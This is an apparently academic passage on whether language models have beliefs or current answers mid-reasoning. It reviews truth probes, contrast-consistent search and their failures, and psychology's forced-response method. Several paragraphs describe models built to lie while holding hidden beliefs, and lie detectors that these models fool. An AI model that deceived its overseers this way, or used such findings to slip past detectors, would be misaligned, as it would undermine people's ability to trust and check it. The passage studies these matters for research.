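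The most important condition here is use, which requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. In their earlier paper *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) imagine someone who forecasts share prices accurately by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts come entirely from what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them, because he invests according to his own predictions. A probe can likewise turn a model's activations into a correct answer that the model never acts on.

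To test whether the model uses the answer in later behaviour, a researcher could record a forced answer from one copy of a prefix and let another copy continue with a task that depends on the result, such as choosing between a box for 350 items and one for 450. Suppose the model, without first writing out the calculation, chooses the larger box on problems where its forced answer is 408 and the smaller box where it is 340. The choice and the forced answer then at least have a common source. The model might still compute the product when it reaches the choice, so the researcher would also need interventions like those described earlier to show that a state already present at the cut affected the choice.

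Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. They suggest it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a single run, so that new information doesn't generally cause a model to drop its beliefs. Forced answers that change and then change back within a few sentences don't meet that standard, but they may not have to meet it to count as beliefs.

### Truth probes and their critics

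Researchers have tried to read beliefs directly by training truth probes, which classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann reconstructed a method by Azaria and Mitchell on a version of LLaMA with 33 billion parameters. After training on statements about other subjects, the probes classified scientific statements with 81–83% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 37–41% when the statements contained a negation, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Roughly half of these statements were true, so the probes did worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53–60%.

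The probes had apparently learned to detect a property that correlates with truth in simple sentences. More varied training data would rule out some such properties, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it could rule out all of them. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is uncontroversial, and nearly all the true ones are also commonly believed or accepted by scientists, so a probe that detected either of those properties would look like a truth probe.

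Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), avoids labels. It pairs each question with the answer "yes" (x⁺) and the answer "no" (x⁻), and trains a probe p to minimise

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term penalises a probe for giving both answers a probability of 0.5. The hope was that few things in a model besides its knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

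Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

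The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes could not tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance, and many of those trained with contrast-consistent search identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the label at the end of the prompt.

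Farquhar and colleagues argue that a model may have many features that behave like truth, because it was trained to predict internet text and so benefits from representing what many different groups and famous people believe. They therefore reject the reply that a model probably has only a few such features, which researchers could list to work out which one is the model's own knowledge. Recent evidence in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* supports their worry. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character.

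Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identify three flawed assumptions in earlier probes and propose a probe with more than two classes, so it doesn't have to label every statement true or false. That would suit interrupted reasoning, where the model may not have an answer yet. But testing better probes still requires models whose beliefs are known. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 such models and confirmed their hidden beliefs from their written reasoning. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

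Part of this criticism does not apply to probes that predict a model's eventual answer, because nobody has to decide what is true to label their training data. The uncle analogy still applies to them in full.

### Whether an unfinished problem has a current answer

All these tests assume that the model has a current answer. A sceptic can accept that models have beliefs and still reject this assumption. Partway through 17 × 24, after writing "17 × 20 = 340", a model may represent that result and the 4 still to multiply, but nothing about the final product. The distribution over forced answers depends on the cue as well as on the question and the prefix. Without the cue, the model predicts the next word of its reasoning, so removing the cue doesn't reveal a more basic distribution over answers. Free continuation gives a distribution over answers without a cue, but it describes where the reasoning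 may end up, not what the model concludes now.

If one cue gives 408 a probability of 0.35 and another gives it 0.80, the sceptic sees no reason to call either figure the model's degree of belief. Averaging them would require weights, and nothing in the model determines how much each cue should count. Levinstein and Herrmann make a related point about prompts in general. A model can base its response on anything the prompt includes or leaves out, so no wording can reveal what the model "really thinks" independently of that context. Dennett and Donald Davidson, another interpretationist, similarly accept that when incompatible sets of beliefs explain a person's behaviour equally well, there may be no fact about which set the person has.

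The best reply to the sceptic is that people's answers also depend on how the question is asked, and we don't usually infer that they have no opinions. A question's wording can give people new information, or it can mask a belief, as panic masked Kate's. Cues can do the same to models. To check for this, researchers could first try each cue on finished reasoning that states the answer, and discard any cue that fails. If the remaining cues agree on an unfinished prefix, and related questions produce matching replies with the same unusual mistakes, there is something stable to call the model's current answer. If the remaining cues still disagree, the sceptic is right about that prefix.

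The dispute therefore has to be settled case by case. The sceptic's position is most plausible near the start of a calculation with several dependent steps, and least plausible for a fact the model can recall at once. We can still ask about the mechanism. The contents of the cache are fixed before the cue arrives, so there is an answer to whether they include 408, even if there is none to what the model believes at that point.

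### Forced early responses in people

Psychologists met a similar problem when they interrupted people's decisions. Meyer, Irwin and colleagues (1988), in *The Dynamics of Cognition and Action*, mixed ordinary trials, in which people finished the task normally, with trials in which a signal demanded an immediate response. They assumed that after the signal, normal processing races against guessing, and that whichever finishes first produces the response. If the two are independent, then for any time t,

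P(response later than t) = P(normal processing later than t) × P(guess later than t).

Researchers estimate the term for normal processing from ordinary trials, then solve for the guesses. They can calculate the accuracy of the guesses in a similar way. Suppose normal processing finishes first on 40% of the interrupted trials and is right 93% of the time, while overall accuracy is 78%. The guesses must then be right (0.78 − 0.40 × 0.93) / 0.60 = 68% of the time. With two possible responses, accuracy above 50% reflects partial information.

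The 93% and 68% come from a real task, in which people judged whether two strings of letters were of the same kind, both words or both non-words. Meyer reports in *Modern mental chronometry* that the accuracy of guesses stayed near chance at first and then levelled off at about 68%, as if one piece of partial information had arrived all at once. When people judged single strings, the accuracy of their guesses rose steadily. That interpretation of the plateau is open to dispute, because a model in which evidence drifts randomly and continuously can also produce one.

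The method would be easier to apply to language models in one respect, because researchers can see which runs had finished by the cut instead of estimating this. But the method requires normal processing to continue alongside the guess, and an answer cue replaces the model's next reasoning tokens. It also requires the guess to use only information the model had already gathered. If the model keeps solving the problem after the cue, the accuracy of its guesses will reflect both partial information and new work. Subtracting its accuracy on the same questions without a reasoning prefix would remove what it can do from the question alone, but not the work of completing a half-finished calculation. The method would therefore have to assume that forced answers report information the model already has, which is the claim in dispute.
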